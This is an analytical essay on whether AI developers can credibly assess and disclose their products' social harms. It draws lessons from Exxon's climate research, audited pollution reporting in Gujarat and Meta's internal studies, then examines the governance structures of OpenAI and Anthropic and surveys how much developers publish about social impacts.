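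Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with the warming that followed. Twelve were consistent once Supran and colleagues allowed for differences between the greenhouse effect the scientists had assumed and the actual one. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in projections from universities and governments.

Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming the temperature would not change. The company's own models averaged 72%. The projections NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

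One projection, which scored 82%, appeared in a 1982 briefing that Exxon marked as proprietary and circulated widely among its managers. In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 a later chief executive, Rex Tillerson, still spoke of uncertainty about "what the principal drivers of climate change are".

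Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed publications, so the company did not keep its science entirely secret. Climate scientists could read those, but voters and shareholders were much more likely to hear from Raymond. A company can therefore publish sound research and still mislead the public. Judging its candor requires comparing its papers with its speeches, advertisements and lobbying.

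Supran and Oreskes have a stake in this debate. Both have given expert input to lawsuits over climate damage and supported campaigns for divestment from fossil fuel companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work of Supran and colleagues. But anyone can check the projections against the temperature record. It is harder to check whether the quotations from executives are typical, although the team found earlier that most of the company's public communications about climate change promoted doubt.

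Exxon's accuracy is only a mildly encouraging sign for AI companies' forecasts. Its scientists were predicting a physical quantity with methods that universities also used. An AI developer forecasting job losses has to predict how employers and governments will behave, which is closer to predicting how farmers would respond to warming.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An outside audit can fail badly if the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has required pollution audits of this kind since 1996. Each plant hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the regulator.

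Under the state's rules against abuse, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, and plants paid an average of about 24,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

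Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different auditing system at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which averaged 45,000 rupees.
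- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

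Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat readings, for example, a plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. The trial is good evidence for the whole package, but it does not show that paying assessors from a central fund would be enough.

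### Facebook's research on teenagers

Facebook, now called Meta, owns Instagram. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described internal slides about the app's effects on teenagers. On one slide, the company's researchers had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

A month before the article appeared, two senators had asked the company for its research on the subject. The company replied with a six-page letter that did not include the studies, and said it kept them confidential to promote "frank and open dialogue" among staff. That May, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, had told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".

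The slides were weaker evidence of harm than the headline suggested. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, the company's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), pointed out that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already reported body image problems. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

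Facebook's samples were also small. According to NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021), the finding about body image came from 150 respondents, and widely reported figures on suicidal thoughts were based on 16 teenagers out of more than 2,500. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that most teenagers will say social media harms them, but that studies using objective measures find "very little to no connection".

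Both sides used this evidence selectively. Critics quoted the teenagers who blamed Instagram and left out those who credited it. Wells and colleagues noted that Mosseri had cited problems with self-reported data as a reason to doubt research on social media. Yet the company's defense consisted largely of self-reports.

A more convincing study would have some people give up the product and see how they fared. Facebook tried this in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen, in a study called Project Mercury. School districts suing the company allege in a court filing that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that the company then ended the project without publishing the results (reported in Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025).

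Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different account in a statement quoted by Legal Reader. He called the study a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better after quitting because they expect to. They couldn't, he said, so the company stopped. That is a serious objection to this kind of study, but Meta could have published it alongside the results.

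Meta seems to have applied a looser statistical standard when the findings were favorable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's researchers accepted a 10% chance of a false positive, rather than the usual 5%, in one published study of benefits to well-being. In later work on possible harm to the 2020 election, Meta's researchers and their academic partners corrected for having run many tests, which is good practice but makes any single effect harder to detect. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but this result did not meet the stricter standard, though it would have met the one used in the well-being study.

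The legal consequences came years later, in March 2026, when a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps. In August a judge added to the jury's penalty, bringing the total to $942 million, less than 2% of Meta's 2025 profit, according to *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

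Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, while denying their allegations, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). A bill that large, more than a quarter of Meta's annual profit, could well deter a company from hiding research, but it could also deter a company from doing the research at all.

### The 2020 election experiments

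Facebook also let 17 outside researchers design experiments directly with the company for a series of studies on the 2020 American election, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. For one of these studies, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Other users kept the normal feed, in which an algorithm chooses what to show.

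The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed. Guess and colleagues concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as growing polarization.

But Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment, introducing 63 emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an unusually strict version of the algorithm. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time Meta introduced the measures. They concluded that the measures may account for much of the 40.9% difference, though the two studies measured untrustworthiness differently and covered slightly different periods.

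Nobody has shown that Meta deceived its partners. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told *Science* that the company had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, Courthouse News reported. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Even if Meta hid nothing, the episode is worrying because capable outsiders with rare access published a result without reporting that the product had changed.

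Companies may also influence which questions academics ask. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, collaboration or employment, but only 20% of the articles disclosed such a tie.

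A tie to a platform doesn't prove bias, since researchers often have to work with a platform to get its data. But authors with ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms work. If companies caused that pattern, they drew attention toward users' mistakes and away from their own designs. Research on mental health showed no such skew.

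### How well the comparison with AI holds

We can't use the Exxon and Facebook cases to estimate how often self-assessment fails, because scandals are a biased sample. Journalists and lawyers uncovered those companies' documents because they suspected wrongdoing, and few people investigate a company that studied its product honestly and fixed it. The drug and pollution studies are better evidence, because they covered thousands of trials and all the eligible plants in two regions.

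AI is closer to Facebook than to Exxon in who holds the data. University scientists could measure the atmosphere without Exxon's permission, and their forecasts were similar to Exxon's. Researchers who want to know how people use an AI model need the developer's records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that technology companies are especially likely to notice harm because they routinely collect data on users. But scientists at these companies generally need the company's approval to publish.

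The finding about who pays should also apply to outside evaluators who depend on an AI developer for fees or access. The Gujarat remedy is harder to copy, because it relied on a second person taking the same reading at the same chimney. Evaluators can rerun an AI security test in the same way, but they can't recheck an effect on friendships or political opinion until researchers agree on what to measure. Even job losses are hard to attribute to AI. Vaguer measures give a company more room to choose a flattering one.

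AI also changes faster than a drug or the climate. Facebook's algorithm changed during a three-month experiment, and a developer may replace a model before outsiders have finished studying it. That is a reason to rely on developers, who can start studying a model before release, and to prefer quick random checks like Gujarat's to studies that take years. The speed helps skeptics in one way, because they can score many forecasts about AI within a year or two, whereas they had to wait decades to score Exxon's.

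Exxon and AI companies differ most clearly in what their executives tell the public. Raymond questioned whether there was a danger, while Amodei and others who run AI companies have warned of catastrophe. Exxon's example is therefore a poor guide to how developers will talk about the largest risks, though it may be more useful for harms that sound less dramatic and are more damaging to admit. One could look for Exxon's pattern at an AI company by comparing what its lobbyists tell legislators with its internal estimate of how many claims handlers its model will replace.

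## Can ownership and board rules protect a developer's judgment from its investors?

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and the directors hire the chief executive, so a chief executive who keeps giving up profit can expect to lose the job. OpenAI and Anthropic instead let a body other than the investors choose most or all of the directors. The hope is that such a board would hold back a dangerous product or publish an unwelcome finding against investors' wishes.

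### A duty that only shareholders can enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI are now both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The statute sets no weights for the three. A director meets the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest for this purpose, even though a director with a fortune in those shares stands to gain or lose by the decision.

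Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people who are merely affected have no right to sue under the statute. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so a plaintiff would need about 22,500 shares. A charity or a rich person could afford that, but a claims handler who had just lost a job probably could not.

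The duty therefore mainly permits directors to give up profit for safety. They can cite it in their defense if a shareholder sues, but nobody outside the company can use it to force them to give up profit. It also adds less protection than it may seem to, because American courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide discretion over matters such as when to release a product.

Directors must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have pursued the public purpose. Anthropic has promised to report publicly every year, starting with its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

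### OpenAI's crisis of 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's directors kept control, and investors such as Microsoft had no seat on the board. On November 17, 2023, the directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after the board removed him, and most of the directors responsible left. The directors had all the legal power they needed, but the company could not run without its staff and funders, who wanted Altman.

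People still disagree about why the directors acted. Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that an independent review attributed their decision to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Gioino writes that safety was reportedly part of the reason. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, believes the directors did not trust Altman to lead OpenAI safely.

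These accounts overlap, because directors who doubt what a chief executive tells them can't judge whether a release is safe. Most of what they know about it comes from him and his staff. Gioino reports that former directors have since testified that Altman misled them.

### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker puts the foundation's stake at 26%, though the $110 billion in new investment that OpenAI announced in February may have diluted it. The foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake, because under a memorandum with California's attorney general it can appoint and remove every director of the business.

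The same memorandum allows the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, but the committee would have to intervene to do so. Normally, Stokel-Walker explains, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release.

The foundation is a charity, so state attorneys general can supervise it. That gives the public an enforcer that public benefit corporation law alone does not provide.

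Gioino reports that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the board of the business. Someone on both boards might have to decide, as a foundation director responsible for protecting the mission, whether to stop a release they had supported as a director of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

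Two members of the OpenAI foundation's board do not also sit on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The other is Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

Even with complete separation, the foundation would have its own financial interest in OpenAI, because it owns a large part of the company. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value would leave the foundation with less to give away. A director who expects the foundation's giving to do a lot of good could find this a more respectable, and perhaps more persuasive, reason to approve a release than personal gain.

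Fried doubts that the new arrangement restrains the foundation's directors any more than the old one did. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that it would probably do nothing "crazy" in the near term. But a governance structure, he said, has to work for decades and under people who have not been chosen yet. He also said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was getting in the way of a share offering.

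### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has split ownership from control by issuing five kinds of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
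| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides most shareholder questions and elects the other three directors. The founders win it whenever they agree. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock after the offering, according to Zinner, but have no general vote.

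Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, which carries these votes, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company.

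The founders' votes don't remove their financial interest in the share price. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which were worth about $21 billion at the November 20 close. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that wealth. After the gift, a founder would still lose about $43 million if the price fell 1%, and the causes that founder supports would lose another $171 million.

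Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust is designed to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose new trustees by majority vote. A trustee therefore needs approval from the other trustees to stay, but not from investors.

Such a system depends heavily on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, described it to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He noted that Anthropic's founders had helped select the first trustees, which could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

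Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the physicist Christopher Stubbs; and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That is a fair worry about catastrophic risks from misaligned models, but for effects on jobs, a former central banker is probably more useful than an AI researcher.

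The Trust also has to use its powers. In early October, the blogger loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. For about five months, then, the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The Trust lacked the majority that its fourth seat would have given it, and under the charter of the time the chief executive broke ties.

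### Who can overrule the Trust

Investors have always had some power over the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the Trust's designers, describes original terms that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. This was a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. Gioino reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could still end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

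The share offering seems to have changed who can overrule the Trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the founders can do so if the employees join them. Employees would presumably join them through their Class E shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees forfeit these shares if they go to work for a rival. Stokel-Walker likewise found that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties.

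The Trust's security depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need to amend it. A popular chief executive might easily win over half the staff in a dispute, but winning over nine in ten would be much harder. Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus, and its amendment terms are a good place to start for anyone who intends to rely on the Trust.

If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the Trust now lies with the managers and staff whose work it is supposed to oversee. This protects the Trust from impatient investors, but it offers less protection in a dispute like OpenAI's, where the staff reversed the board's decision in four days without a formal vote.

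### A profitable release that the Trust opposes

Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that would earn it a lot of money, but the trustees believe the model has a 30% chance of causing serious harm. Who could stop the release?

Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees of its Trust any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The trustees therefore could not directly stop a company decision, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), based on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the Trust as able to do so. The trustees can advise the company and choose directors who share their concerns.

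The four directors the Trust elects could order a delay or even dismiss the chief executive, because they are a majority of the board, which supervises management. But they don't take instructions from the trustees. They owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and after hearing from the company's researchers they might decide that the risk was closer to 5%.

The trustees could then replace the directors, but the model might be on sale before the new ones met. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management leave such a decision to the board, so the directors might not get a vote beforehand unless they asked for one. Before the offering, according to loops, Anthropic had to warn the Trust about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but selling access to a model that stays on Anthropic's computers may not count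 as a transfer.

The founders could stop the release most easily, because Dario Amodei could decide, as chief executive, not to go ahead. If the founders wanted to release the model and the board refused, their 50.1% would not help them, since it lets them elect only three directors. They would have to either persuade the directors or win over the employees and overrule the Trust.

Amazon and Google have no vote to push the release through, but suppliers have some influence through their contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public copy. A delay that reduced revenue enough might therefore reduce funding. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic. About $10 billion of Google's financing remained after the offering, which is small beside the $117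 billion Anthropic had just raised.

Public shareholders could sell. Those with $2 million in shares could also sue over how the directors balanced profit and purpose, but they would probably lose if the directors had informed themselves properly. The people the model might harm would have no formal part in the decision.

OpenAI's safety committee could halt a comparable release without replacing any directors. OpenAI's overseers therefore have more direct power over its products than Anthropic's do, although Anthropic's have a smaller financial stake in their company.

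### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no such guardians. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of the public benefit form. The company had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Outsiders shouldn't place much weight on a public purpose that owners can drop so easily.

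Founders who hold a majority of the votes can ignore other shareholders. This gives them some of the freedom that Anthropic and OpenAI sought by more complicated means, but the founders decide whether to use it for the public's benefit. Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes when Facebook declined to give senators its research on teenagers and when it ended Project Mercury, so no other shareholder could have forced either decision on him. Advertising revenue, competition and the fear of bad publicity were enough to create a conflict of interest without any threat from investors.

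Founder control is also common and has not been bad for investors. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because stronger companies are better able to demand these terms. Still, the figures are little evidence that founders with extra votes usually sacrifice profit for other goals.

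### When guardians defeat their own purpose

A mission guardian is a person or body that can overrule investors to protect a company's stated purpose. Fried and Idan Reiter argued in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that guardians can harm investors and cause the opposite of what the guardians want. Gioino's article describes Fried and Reiter's main example.

When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever.

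Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales under an Israeli company's license. In 2022, Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, overrode them and gave the company a permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. He thinks the directors who fired Altman wanted a safer company, but Altman is still there and they are gone, as are leading researchers who cared about safety. He argues that a guardian who provokes the people with money and staff can lose everything at once, though he does not call the directors bad people or say they did the wrong thing.

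The financial damage to Unilever is harder to attribute to the guardians. Its market value fell by $20 to $26 billion in the months after the announcement, but its unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business in January 2022 also pushed the shares down. OpenAI is also a doubtful example. If the independent review was right, the directors did not act over safety, so the case shows only that a board can fail to remove a popular chief executive. Some of the researchers might have left anyway.

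Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever installed such guardians, the third being Anthropic. That sample is tiny and may depend on a narrow definition. Charitable foundations have controlled the Danish companies Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk for decades without anything similar happening, though the foundations are also large shareholders and so have less reason to fight over profit. Guardians' successes are also harder to see than their failures, because when managers drop a reckless plan that they expect the guardians to oppose, it goes unreported.

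Fried preferred Anthropic's structure in June because investors could end the Trust. He called this power a "kill switch" and thought it would make the trustees cautious. He expected them to push the company in their preferred direction but back off before investors became angry enough to remove them. That way they would keep their positions, unlike the guardians at OpenAI.

A Trust that backs off whenever investors are angry gives no protection in the cases Anthropic created it for. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a blog post about the Trust's earlier terms, complained that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post accepted that the task was difficult for anyone, because the Trust has to act against people with enormous sums at stake. An agreement could leave the Trust powerless in practice even if nobody intended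 that.

Both sides have a point, and how much of one depends on the size of the majority needed to remove the guardians. If a bare majority is enough, the guardians can do very little that investors dislike, but if removal takes nearly everyone, they can act whenever a modest minority agrees with them. Guardians whom nobody could remove would worry Fried most, and should probably worry the public too, since nobody elected them either.

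The new terms complicate the dispute, which was based on the assumption that the threat to the Trust came from investors. If founders and employees now hold power over the Trust, trustees should worry less about a falling share price and more about losing the staff's support. Anthropic's employees have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk, so they might well support trustees who opposed a dangerous model, but they seem less likely to support trustees who opposed a safe and profitable one that puts insurance staff out of work. Nobody knows how employees would act, because the Trust has not yet faced an open fight.

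### What a board can know

Better board rules could improve a developer's forecasts by changing which research it funds. If a company would release a model whatever a study of its risks found, a board that wanted only profit would refuse to fund the study, but one that took its public purpose seriously would fund it and wait for the results before deciding on the release.

That board would still have to know which study to order and would depend on the company's own staff to carry it out. Disinterested directors who are told the risk is 5% will approve the release in good conscience even if the true risk is 30%. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that their chief executive had not been candid with them, and their power to fire him did not get them the information.

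Anthropic's trustees face a similar problem when they look at society as a whole. They write closing comments for the company's annual public benefit report, but the company chooses the measures and assesses its own progress. Bernanke could ask how many claims handlers Claude will replace by 2029, and would be better able than most people to spot a bad answer. But the estimate would still come from Anthropic, and checking it would require payroll records that neither the company nor the Trust has.

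## What do developers find out and publish about the social effects of their products?

Trustees and legislators who want to know how a model affects people depend on what someone has measured and released. In 2025, four teams of researchers examined how much AI developers release, and all four found large gaps. The teams used different criteria, and OpenAI ranked first on one team's measure but scored below average on another's.

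### What developers report when they release a model

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues read 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, most of which were written entirely by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret.

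Developers averaged 0.77, and outsiders averaged 2.64. In the reports released with their models, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labelers and moderators at all.

Part of the gap between developers and outsiders probably comes from how the team collected its sources. It found outside evaluations by searching for each subject, and it kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. An outside paper that didn't cover privacy would not have counted toward the privacy average, whereas a developer that didn't cover it got a zero. So the scores are good evidence that developers skip most of these subjects, but they don't show that developers' tests are three times worse than outsiders' tests.

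The average score for reporting on the environment also fell, from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Different companies released models in the two periods, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported detailed tests for bias with its early Llama models but mentioned the subject only vaguely with its latest.

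A developer can study all seven subjects before anyone uses the model. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use it, including those on trust, inequality and employment. A developer could therefore score 3 on every subject without reporting anything about how its model affects claims handlers.

To find out why developers report so little, the team interviewed ten people from commercial and nonprofit developers in September 2025. One said that companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies "just don't report anything". A third person, or perhaps the same one, said that their company gave bias some attention, but that "given the current political climate" it was "something we downplay".

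Other reasons were more innocent. Whether an answer is biased often depends on who is asking and why, so it is hard to write a good bias test for a general-purpose model. A developer that rents its computers may not know their location, which it needs to estimate emissions. Some nonprofits lack the staff.

Difficulty doesn't explain why environmental reporting has declined, though, since companies used to do it, or why sensitive content gets the most attention. Interviewees attributed that attention to concern for reputation, because a company's risk managers understand how embarrassing it is when a chatbot produces hate speech. This is roughly what one would expect if developers mostly study the harms that cost them money. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common each motive is, and at least one interviewee was partly describing other companies.

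### What company researchers write about

Companies also publish research papers separately from their releases. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research, then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these topics.

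The figure for the universities was only 6%. Professors don't lose sales when they find a harm, so commercial incentives can't be the whole reason for such low numbers. University researchers rarely have data on how people use commercial models. Strauss and colleagues also blame an intellectual fashion, which began with worries about human extinction, for treating the model itself as the source of danger rather than the product around it.

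The commercial pattern is clearer in individual subjects. The table divides the team's counts by each group's total output, after adjusting for shared authorship.

| Subject | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 4 | 4 |

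Companies wrote twice as often as universities about errors, which annoy paying customers, but a third as often about misinformation, which mostly harms other people. Medicine fits this pattern less well, since hospitals are customers too.

These counts are small. The last row represents about six company papers, none of which covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words, and Strauss and colleagues left out the system cards that companies publish with their models. But most of those cards describe tests done before release, so including them would have added little about what happened afterwards.

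### Transparency scores and White House promises

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, from the sources of training data to the number of people using each product. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Some of that fall reflects harder indicators and the addition of secretive companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously released. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing, how people use their models, and what effect that use has.

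Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions. Comparing the others with IBM is slightly unfair, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which tend to ask for documentation, and has fewer secrets that a frontier developer would want.

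Sixteen of the companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including promises about research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company on public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that it had kept them. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%.

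A zero in this study means the team found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them barely develop models, and others may have good security they prefer not to describe. Still, a public promise is of little use to the public if nobody can check whether the company kept it.

One commitment was to give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society. Wang and colleagues took four indicators from its wording: empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. A company could satisfy all four without studying job losses. This helps explain how OpenAI scored 83% on this commitment but only 0.74 out of 3 in Reuel and colleagues' assessment.

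### OpenAI's economists

Counting publications can't reveal what a company found and kept to itself. For that, outsiders mostly rely on employees and former employees.

In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. According to eWeek's summary of the story, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI in September, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". *Wired*'s sources said that at least one other member of the team had left. Cunningham, who co-wrote OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (METR's *Tom Cunningham*).

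After that departure, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he was not against discussing hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and also put AI into the world, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes."

One could read this as a respectable commitment to fix problems as well as describe them. It also gives managers a reason to hold back a finding until they can announce a remedy with it. A company has no remedy for most of the job losses its customers cause, so the delay could be long, and outsiders can't tell a long delay from suppression.

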